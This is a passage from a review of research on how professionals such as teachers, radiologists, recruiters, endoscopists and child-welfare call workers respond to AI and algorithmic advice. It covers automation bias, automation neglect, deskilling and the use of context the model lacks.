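*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the largest of the label experiments with professionals. In it, 1,339 Greek schoolteachers saw a student's five-part exercise, already marked 5 out of 10, and a list of the parts the student had got right. The mark was too low in the harsh version, where the student had four parts right and deserved 8, and too high in the lenient version, where the student had one part right and deserved 2. Teachers were randomly assigned to read that the 5 came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system.

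The teachers then gave their own mark. The researchers measured its distance from the fair mark and called this the grading fairness gap. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3 in either version.

| | Harsh version (fair mark 8) | Lenient version (fair mark 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap when a colleague gave the 5 | 1.39 | 1.94 |
| Average gap when an algorithm gave the 5 | 1.59 | 1.82 |
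| Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an algorithm had given it. The researchers describe the gap as 22% larger, dividing a difference of 0.30 by the gap of 1.39 for marks attributed to a colleague. The 0.30 is adjusted for the teachers' age, education, experience, usual leniency and other characteristics. The unadjusted difference is 0.20, or about 14%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

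When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues then analysed the two versions together and found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error. This combined test is better evidence than the separate results that teachers treat strict and generous algorithms differently.

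The mark itself seems to have mattered far more than the label. Teachers who believed that a colleague had given the harsh 5 still ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, almost half of the original three-point error, even though they had a list from which they could work out the answer. Labelling the 5 as an algorithm's added another 0.30 points, or a tenth of the original error. In the lenient version, nearly two thirds of the error remained under a colleague's name. Some of that may be kindness, because some teachers might have given a struggling student more than 2 anyway, and the experiment can't rule this out since every teacher saw a 5 before marking. Even so, the comparison suggests that Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right about most of the effect, and that an AI label can add to it.

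Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accept strictness from an algorithm because a harsh mark makes it look competent. After marking, the teachers rated the source of the 5. Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. (They estimated these shares separately, and the two overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%.) But the teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The ratings also came after the decision, so a teacher who had let a harsh mark stand may have rated its source more highly to justify having done so.

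Monash University's press release *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes younger, better-qualified and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The effect was statistically clear in those groups and not in their opposites, but in the paper the researchers advise caution because the confidence intervals overlap for some of these comparisons. The press release's stronger point is a warning from Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, that small uncorrected errors add up across thousands of students and classrooms. A grading system that marks too harshly could affect every school that uses it, rather than just the students of one harsh teacher.

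In comments at the end of the survey, three quarters of the teachers who expressed reservations about AI marking raised moral or ethical concerns, mostly that it would ignore a student's circumstances, such as illness, learning difficulties or abuse at home. One teacher asked how to grade a child from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. The exercise contained no such details, so the experiment cannot show whether these teachers would have overruled an algorithm for the sake of a particular child.

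### Effort, pay and first impressions

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, kept the AI label throughout and varied the working conditions. They recruited 2,784 people online to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each figure came with the words "according to the AI", though the researchers had prepared them all by hand. They scored only the last seven figures, four of which were wrong. They varied three things independently:

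- **Effort.** Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. The others only had to mark it as wrong.
- **First impressions.** The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest.
- **Pay.** Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

People who had to type in a correction rejected fewer figures, which fits the theory that people defer to save effort. But they rejected fewer correct figures as well as fewer wrong ones, so they were no less accurate. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis.

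Whether the first three figures were right or wrong had no measurable effect on how people treated the rest. This is only weak evidence against the idea that early successes build trust and early failures destroy it, because nobody told the participants which figures were wrong. Someone who had missed three errors had no reason to become suspicious.

The bonus did not help either. Shaw and Nave's participants resisted faulty advice more often when they had both payment and immediate feedback, so the feedback rather than the payment may have caused the improvement. The bonus here may also have been too small, or the task too hard for extra effort to help much.

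Beck and colleagues emphasise a different result, which comes from the roughly half of participants who had answered a survey a week earlier. Those who were more favourable to AI missed more errors. This is a correlation, since researchers could not assign attitudes at random, but it held after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. In the X-ray experiment, by contrast, radiologists thought less of AI advice but followed it anyway. General scepticism about AI may make people check more carefully, even if a low opinion of one piece of advice does not.

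The type of error mattered much more than any of the working conditions. Participants handled 82% of misspelt figures correctly, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category in the table, but they caught only 31% of errors that broke an accounting rule in the instructions. Many of these misses were probably due to confusion rather than deference to the machine. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know a particular accounting distinction, and only 21% of participants accepted it. People who do not understand a rule will accept bad advice and reject good advice, and researchers can infer little from either mistake about how those people regard the machine.

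### Shortlists that favour one race

In the experiments so far, each piece of advice was either right or wrong. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues studied a decision in which no single recommendation was a mistake. They asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 kinds of job, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. According to the University of Washington, participants saw five candidates at a time and chose three to interview. Two of the five were white men, and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equally good qualifications. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the purpose of the study. Names and affiliations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, indicated each candidate's race.

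In the first round, participants had no AI advice and chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. They did the same when simulated AI recommendations favoured neither group. When the recommendations were moderately biased, at rates like those the researchers had measured in real models, participants' choices leaned towards whichever group the AI preferred. When the bias was severe and the AI recommended candidates of only one race, about 90% of choices matched its recommendations.

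This 90% is not comparable to the failure rates in the medical experiments, because four of the five candidates were equally good and a participant lost nothing in quality by choosing the ones the AI recommended. Using the advice to break a tie is reasonable on any one shortlist. The discrimination appears only across many shortlists, so a reviewer has to notice the pattern to stop it. The study also had no human recommender for comparison, and participants might have followed a prejudiced colleague just as closely.

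Wilson, who led the research, cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said that they did not reject applicants without human review. These organisations may regard the review as protection against a biased model, but reviewers in this experiment removed very little of the model's bias, even though they had shown little bias of their own. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand reduced the bias by 13%.

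### When clinicians ignore good advice

An experiment that tests only whether people accept bad advice will miss cases where they reject good advice. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in four medical studies covering 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. The clinicians agreed with the AI up to 81% of the time. Because agreement is not the same as influence, the researchers also measured how much the AI changed the quality of decisions. This effect varied widely between the studies and was greatest for X-rays.

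The main finding in the study of MRI scans was self-anchoring, the researchers' term for clinicians keeping a wrong first answer despite correct advice from the AI. The measure compares the odds of this with the odds of abandoning a wrong answer for the AI's correct one. A score of 1 would mean that the two were equally common, and the MRI score was 6.94. These clinicians needed to rely more on the AI's advice. If the researchers had counted only the errors clinicians made by following the AI, they might have recommended more scepticism and made matters worse.

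### Error rates and real consequences

Researchers who plant errors also decide how many to plant. The mammography suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, which Sánchez considers far above the rate for systems in clinical use. The experiment can therefore measure how readers respond to a wrong suggestion, but not how many patients a real system would harm. That also depends on how often the system is wrong and how well the readers would do alone. A decision aid raises overall accuracy when:

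Share of advice that is wrong < (accuracy with right advice − accuracy alone) ÷ (accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice)

The very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the machine's advice was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. The experiment had no unaided group, so the calculation here assumes they would have been right 75% of the time alone. Under that assumption, the advice would lower their average accuracy if it were wrong in more than about 20% of cases (the 7.3-point gain from right advice divided by the 36.8-point difference between right and wrong advice). A system that was wrong in 30% of cases would therefore make them less accurate on average, and one that was wrong in 5% would make them more accurate, even though they followed its errors just as readily.

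The calculation also assumes that people treat a wrong suggestion the same way however rare it is. Someone who has seen 500 correct suggestions in a row may check the next one less carefully than someone who has seen ten, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Researchers may choose mistakes that an attentive expert should notice, while the Madrid doctors often made the same mistakes as the assistant without seeing its advice. Even an independent reviewer would find such shared errors harder to catch. The trials in Pakistan and Madrid both used GPT-4o, which newer models have since outperformed, so the errors in them are a poor guide to how often current systems fail.

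No patient, student or applicant was harmed by a wrong answer in these experiments, and the participants had little to lose. The Greek teachers, for example, earned €0.50 for charity by completing the survey. The effect of higher stakes is hard to predict, because accountability made Skitka's participants more careful, but fear of blame can also lead people to defer. There is less evidence from real consultations, but in one trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not tell from doctors' notes whether the doctors had received help from a chatbot.

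A written case also gives the person and the machine much the same information. The Pakistani doctors could not ask a patient another question, and the Greek teachers knew nothing about the student except the answers on the page. A mediator coming out of a caucus has heard things that are not in the model's input, and these experiments did not test whether people use such knowledge to correct a machine.

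## Experiments on facts the model does not have

A person who has a model's output may not look for a case-specific fact, or may know it and give it the wrong weight. Some researchers have studied these failures by giving people information and withholding it from the model.

### Radiologists with and without a patient's history

A shadow on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is a likely explanation if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer becomes more likely if the patient does not. An AI system trained only on images cannot take into account whether the patient has a cough.

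In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read the X-rays of real past patients. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI system's estimated probability of each condition and whether they saw the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The radiologists knew that the AI had used only the image.

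The radiologists gave their own probability for each condition. Agarwal and colleagues compared this with a standard of 1 (present) or 0 (absent), based on the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists who had seen both the image and the history.

| | With neither | Effect of AI | Effect of history | Extra effect of having both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the AI's estimate | 0.212 | −0.040 | −0.001 | 0.002 |
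| Distance from the specialists' standard | 0.226 | 0.003 | −0.009 | 0.001 |
| Seconds spent on each patient | 154 | 5.9 | 8.1 | −1.2 |

The AI's estimates were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own moved closer to them but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's history, however, improved accuracy by about 4%. That benefit is small and somewhat uncertain, because it falls to 0.004 and is no longer statistically significant in the cases where the specialists' verdict was clear.

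The last column matters most for contextual judgement. If AI advice made radiologists neglect the history, the history should have helped them less when they also had the advice. The estimated loss is 0.001, with a standard error of 0.005 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.009 to 0.011. The experiment therefore found no sign of neglect, but it could easily have missed some, because the interval includes effects large enough to eliminate the benefit of the history or nearly double it.

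Radiologists who had the AI's estimates also spent slightly longer on each patient, which suggests they were still thinking. However, the patient's history was already on the screen, so the experiment could only test whether radiologists used it, not whether they would have looked for it.

### Too little weight, sometimes in the wrong direction

To explain why good advice did not help, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source:

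Log-odds of the final estimate = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds of the radiologist's own estimate

The odds of a condition are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and taking logarithms allows separate pieces of evidence to be added. An ideal reasoner would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and the radiologist's own opinion (d = 1), and would count only the evidence that the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias, because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion.

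These radiologists got worse when the AI's estimate was uncertain. Giving that estimate too little weight cannot alone explain this, because someone who adjusts their judgement in the right direction, but not far enough, still improves. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, even though both came largely from the same image.

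Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who has studied the X-ray puts this patient's chance at 50%. The AI's estimate is 30%. That is twice the usual rate, so if she treats it as new evidence, the weights above would raise her estimate to about 56%. But the AI has probably picked up the same shadow that had already raised her estimate, and treated it as weaker evidence of the condition than she did, so she should probably lower her estimate.

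The data fit this account. When the AI's estimates were between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw them gave higher probabilities on average than they did without them, whereas an ideal reasoner would have given lower ones. In 22.5% of assessments, double counting should have pushed radiologists in the wrong direction, and seeing the AI's estimate moved them 0.042 further from the standard. In another 25.1%, it should have pushed them in the right direction without overshooting, and they moved 0.095 closer. In the rest, where the theory makes no firm prediction, they moved 0.032 further away. Across all assessments, these effects roughly cancel out.

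Economists call this kind of double counting correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more general theory of when AI assistance does harm because people combine it imperfectly with what they already know. The evidence that radiologists double count is good but indirect. Agarwal and colleagues inferred it from how well different models fitted the data, and they did not register this part of the analysis in advance. Radiologists also varied, and 48% of them improved with the AI.

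The AI's advantage over the radiologists also depends on the standard used to judge accuracy. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the specialists' opinion with the average assessment of other participants who had seen the patient's history, the AI beat only 43% of the radiologists. If the AI was less accurate than the specialists' standard suggests, the radiologists made less of a mistake by giving it little weight.

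Underuse of AI advice does not seem to be unique to this experiment. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which people also gave AI recommendations too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, attributed this underuse more to people's overconfidence in their own information than to a low opinion of the AI.

People can underuse advice on average and still be misled when it is wrong, so these results are compatible with the mammography experiment, in which even very experienced radiologists did badly when given a wrong suggestion. The format may also explain some of the difference, since readers in the mammography experiment saw a single suggested category, while readers here saw a probability.

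Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without the AI. Their rule sorts patients by the AI's estimate, so it ignores each patient's history. If that history contradicted a confident AI estimate, no radiologist would see the case and catch the error. The rule may still produce better results on average, but it gives up the chance to catch broken-leg cases, which are the best reason for keeping a person involved.

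### Splitting the difference

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2026), Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. The participants sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with much the same weights whether or not their private information was valuable. This habit raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

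In a hypothetical example, Maria plans home care for people leaving hospital. A model uses each client's medical record to forecast how many hours of care they will need each week, and Maria always averages its forecast with her own. One client tells her that the daughter who looks after him is about to move abroad. Another seems tired on the day she visits.

| | Daughter moving abroad | Client seems tired |
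|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast (hours a week) | 20 | 20 |
| Maria's own forecast | 40 | 28 |
| Maria's final figure | 30 | 24 |
| Hours the client turns out to need | 40 | 20 |
| Error | 10 too few | 4 too many |

Maria relied on the model too much for the first client and too little for the second, so a different fixed weight would not correct both errors. If she moved only a quarter of the way towards the model for both clients, she would give the first 5 hours too few and the second 6 too many.

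She might even learn the wrong lesson from experience. Suppose she meets ten clients who seem tired for every one who is losing a carer. Going halfway every time would produce a total error of 50 hours across the eleven, compared with 20 if she always followed the model. Following the model is the best fixed rule she could adopt, but all 20 hours of error would fall on the man whose daughter is leaving.

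Maria talked to the client, learned about the daughter and worked out exactly what that meant for his care. She lost the benefit of that judgement when she averaged it with a forecast that did not take the daughter into account. Someone looking only at her final figures might conclude that she had not listened.

She would do better to start from the model's 20 hours and adjust only for the new fact, adding 20 hours for the daughter's departure and nothing for the tiredness. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* argues mathematically for asking people for this adjustment instead of a complete forecast. If people's judgements contain random error, asking them only about information the algorithm lacks leads to more accurate predictions.

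Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong also found that telling participants which inputs the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, reduced their prediction error by 25%, presumably because they could see which of the facts they knew were missing from it. Training people to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of private information reduced error by 34%. However, the participants were forecasting product sales, which is very different from making decisions about people. It is harder to state how a prediction should be adjusted because someone is frightened or ashamed.

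The radiologists may have been averaging in a similar way. The AI's estimates influenced them about as much when they had the patient's history (0.038) as when they didn't (0.040). This is only weak evidence, because most histories probably contained nothing decisive. If a radiologist gave the AI less weight only in the few cases where the history was decisive, the average would hardly change.

### Whether better AI makes people look less

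An experiment can measure whether people seek out information only if they have to do something to get it. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview. Sections of each CV stayed hidden until the recruiter clicked on them, so the clicks and the time spent showed how much effort each recruiter made.

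Recruiters judged candidates only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua could check their judgements because the applications came from an international survey that had tested this ability. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and were told how accurate it was.

Dell'Acqua expected the better AI to produce worse decisions. For example, suppose a recruiter can always find the right answer by reading the whole CV, but cares a tenth as much about avoiding that effort as about getting the answer right. Reading the CV is then worthwhile only if the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. A recruiter whose AI is right 85% of the time will therefore read every CV and make no mistakes, while one whose AI is right 95% of the time will read none and be wrong in 5% of cases.

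Recruiters with the 75% AI did make more effort than those with the 85% AI. They spent longer on the applications, were less likely to accept a recommendation automatically, and made more accurate assessments. These differences came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

The effect of the AI's quality on accuracy is doubtful. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters made the right interview decision 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. The difference between the two AI groups was barely statistically significant, and only on a measure that also counted the recruiters' confidence.

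Collins also points out that the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time without a recruiter. The recruiters who used it scored nearly 11 points lower, so they must have overridden correct advice in at least one decision in ten. They were not simply accepting the AI's advice, and would have been more accurate if they had. The theory depends on effort leading to the right answer, but these recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they worked alone.

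The finding on effort is more credible, although its cause is unclear. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the other as performing "well" and making "some". Recruiters may have responded to this wording, to the percentages or to their practice rounds with the AI.

### Looking less or combining badly

The results on effort come from different comparisons, so they may not conflict. Dell'Acqua compared a better AI with a worse one and found that recruiters looked less closely when their AI was better. Agarwal and colleagues compared AI with no AI and found that radiologists spent about 4% longer on each patient when they had AI estimates. The radiologists also had the AI's probabilities to read, so their longer readings don't prove that they studied the history as carefully as before.

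The clearest drop in information seeking was in Lyell's prescribing experiment, where medical students looked up less when they had advice than when they worked unaided. This is good evidence that advice can discourage checking, but weaker evidence about context, because checking a prescription against the available information differs from finding out something about the patient that the system was never given. The data on recruiters' clicks have a similar limitation, because the CVs and the algorithms drew on the same survey. A recruiter who left a section unopened may have missed little that the AI had not already used.

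Experts may also leave context out of their reasoning for reasons unrelated to AI. In *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of radiologists' written reasoning about chest X-rays, radiologists mentioned the available clinical context in 54.9% of records. The rate was similar for trainees and senior staff. If radiologists using an AI system mentioned clinical context half the time, this could be their normal practice.

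The experiments with private information therefore provide stronger evidence for the claim that people combine context badly with advice than for the claim that advice makes people stop attending to context. Dell'Acqua's method could test the second claim more directly if the hidden sections contained facts that the AI lacked, such as the patient's cough, and if some participants worked without the AI. If participants with the AI clicked on those sections less often than participants without it, that would show a loss of attention to context, regardless of their accuracy.

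## Studies of systems in use in hospitals, child protection and courts

The recruiters' decisions in Dell'Acqua's experiment did not affect anyone's employment. People who use a decision aid at work make decisions with real consequences, and the errors they encounter are probably much rarer than those planted in experiments. Their colleagues may notice a mistake or make the same one. Users also work with the same system for months or years, long enough to learn its weaknesses, stop checking its output, or ignore it altogether.

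Studies of systems in use capture real working conditions, but they usually give weaker evidence about causes. Researchers cannot deliberately give a child protection worker a false score, and they often do not know what the right decision would have been. The most informative studies randomise who gets the aid or take advantage of an accident.

### Doctors' notes with and without a chatbot

PreA is a chatbot that interviews patients while they wait to see a specialist. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of it, run in early 2025 with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two thirds of the patients talked to PreA for about three and a half minutes, some with a staff member's help. PreA then wrote a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, and the specialist read it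 in about 15 seconds. For the other patients, the specialist saw only the patient's age and sex.

Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average when patients had used the PreA chatbot alone, compared with 4.41 minutes without it. Despite the shorter visits, these patients rated their doctors as more attentive (3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.36). This counts against the concern that doctors given an AI summary will neglect the patient. However, the patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, and a doctor who already knows a patient's history may seem more attentive without listening more closely.

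The researchers also tested whether PreA had changed what doctors wrote. They trained a program to identify which notes in a sample of 876 clinical notes were for patients who had used PreA. Its F1 score, which combines the share of PreA notes it found with the share of its PreA labels that were correct, was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. About two thirds of the notes were for PreA patients, so tossing a coin for each note would also have scored about 0.57. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ detectably between the two groups either. The researchers call this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

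That conclusion is too strong. The researchers had doctors read the report on the patient's phone so that nobody could copy and paste it into the notes. But a doctor could still read "gastritis", ask nothing further and type "gastritis", leaving the same note as one who had reached the diagnosis alone. The program also looked for a general pattern, so it could easily have missed a few patients whose diagnosis changed because of a wrong suggestion.

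The doctors' notes were also sparse. When experts compared them with PreA's reports, the diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%, and in the rest the doctor had written no diagnosis. When the doctor had written one, it therefore agreed with the chatbot's more than 90% of the time, but this may simply be because both were right about the same patients. Unlike the Madrid study, this trial offered no way to compare doctors' unaided diagnoses with suggestions they had not seen, because patients in the control group never spoke to the chatbot.

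The doctors' own answers suggest some influence. Of the 111 specialists, 72 rated PreA as useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses as a feature they valued, so they probably used the diagnoses at least sometimes.

### Colonoscopy after AI

Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability after a period of working with a decision aid. It could harm patients even when the aid is not in use. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for deskilling among 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen, then used it on some days but not others.

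The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Every doctor in the study used the AI, so there was no comparison group, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study included 795 examinations from before the AI was introduced and 1,382 from after, counting those done with AI. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients'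 age and sex but had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, describes the missing inspection times and the remaining differences between patients as serious weaknesses.

In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without AI a few months earlier. The difference could be chance. If it is real, a change in patients or workload would easily explain it, since it would lower detection both with and without AI. Deskilling could also explain it, but only if the AI made up for only part of the loss.

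Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, which is closer to complacency than to lost ability. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) instead propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors less often practise the part of the task that the machine does well and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating.

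Two other studies found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at a Japanese centre where half the examination rooms had AI.

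| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided examinations compared | Before AI arrived, and on AI-free days afterwards | Before using AI, and after giving it up | Over three years, in rooms without AI |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm | An adenoma |
| Result for experienced doctors | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% before, 27.2% after | No decline (novices excluded) |
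| Result for less experienced doctors | Not studied | 31.9% before, 36.3% after | Not reported separately |

The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is fairly informative. Their odds of finding a polyp after giving up AI were 0.93 times what they had been before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, although the two studies counted different things. But AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors did find more with AI, but up to two years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss.

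Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may also differ because the effect is temporary and disappears once doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Japanese study counts against this, because its doctors kept working both with and without AI and did not get worse. However, it was not randomised, and three years of experience might again have masked a decline. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team accept that the studies differ too much for a firm conclusion.

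The evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore weak, and Sánchez also treats the Polish result as a signal that needs testing. All three studies concern spotting something on a screen, and a doctor's ability to notice that a patient is frightened might erode faster, more slowly or not at all.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the tool as estimating the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse, but staff have discretion over others, such as neglect or truancy. Discretionary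 referrals made up 79% of the total in 2017, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

The score is calculated from administrative records, including those on earlier welfare referrals, behavioural health and contact with the criminal justice system. The worker also has information from the call. A caller might report that a violent former partner moved back in yesterday, which no database would show yet.

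Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault had been giving the model wrong inputs, often a zero where a family's record contained information. As a result, some workers had seen scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017. Their study was close to an experiment with planted errors, but it used the cases of real families.

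The workers did take the tool into account. After it arrived, they still investigated about 45% of calls, but they investigated more of the high-risk calls and fewer of the low-risk ones. For calls that scored 18 or more for removal, the screen displayed a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. Even so, they investigated only 66% of these calls.

They were especially good at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because when workers investigated a call with an understated score in this range, the agency offered the family services more than half the time, compared with 15% for the other calls.

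They did less well with scores that were too high, though these made little difference to their decisions except at the top of the scale. When the screen wrongly labelled a call as mandatory, they investigated 57% of the time. Some of those families may have needed a visit for reasons outside the score, but others were probably investigated because of a software fault.

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people who are free to overrule a model can protect families from its errors. The study is good evidence for this, because the workers did not know about the fault and were deciding real cases. It is weaker evidence of contextual judgement, because the workers could open the records that the model had misread. Some may have corrected the score by reading the file, without learning anything new from the caller. The data do not show whether they relied on the file or the call.

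Workers investigated calls that deserved the mandatory label about as often when the displayed score was far too low as when it was correct. They investigated 71% of such calls after the tool was introduced, up from 58% before. Seeing a score, even a wrong one, may have prompted them to read more of the family's history, or the fault may have affected calls that were serious for other reasons.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these workers had learned the job without a score. Someone who joined later would never have had to judge a family from the raw records alone, and might be slower to notice a score that did not fit. The findings are almost nine years old, so they are a poor guide to how newer staff behave.

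### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and agree on which families to investigate. The researchers randomly assigned, by household, whether the team could see the scores of 4,681 children. Using the score was voluntary, and the teams wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

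The model predicted whether a child would be removed from home, using mostly past contact with child protection and not the current allegation. A child with a long history could therefore score high even if the new report did not describe abuse, and a child with no history could score low despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse. The workers knew this because their training covered such examples. This kind of knowledge improved forecasts in Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong's experiment.

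The main outcomes came from hospital records, so they did not depend on whether anyone had investigated the family. Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer admissions for injuries than the control group. They also did 0.05 standard deviations better (p = 0.046) on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, and the share of children in the worst 1% of the index was 60% lower.

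These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them or the analysis of the worst 1%. The p-value of 0.046 is also just below the conventional cut-off of 0.05. Injuries are only a proxy for abuse, because children are also injured in accidents.

The teams achieved this improvement by shifting investigations towards children who later turned out to be at greater risk of harm, whatever their scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. If they had been deferring to the model, investigations should have risen with the score.

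Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the notes that teams typed during their discussions. When the score was available, facts that the model lacked, such as who lived in the household and what had recently changed, seemed to be more prominent in the notes. The benefits were concentrated in complex cases, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty. The researchers suggest that the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation.

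If that is right, a decision aid can make people attend more to context, not less as critics fear. But the notes are indirect evidence. The person typing may have written less about history because the score already summarised it, leaving other matters with a larger share of the notes. The group setting may also have mattered, because the decision had to be unanimous and a worker inclined to accept the score had to persuade four colleagues.

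Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone. Letting the algorithm decide alone would have been illegal, and the study had no group of families for which it did, so this estimate depends on modelling.

The effect on racial disparities is less certain. In the control group, teams investigated Black children much more often than other children with similar risk factors. When shown the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, with no detectable increase in harm. But Black children were only about 4% of the sample. Grimon and Mills report that two studies with weaker designs, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) and by Rittenhouse and colleagues (2024), also found smaller racial disparities in child protection after agencies adopted algorithms, though the effects on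 children's welfare were less clear. In Allegheny, De-Arteaga and colleagues found only slight reductions in disparities.

### Judges and risk scores

A child protection model is meant to serve the same aim as the social worker who uses it, which is to protect the child. A judge, however, has to weigh public safety, fairness and how much the defendant is to blame, among other things, and a risk score addresses only public safety.

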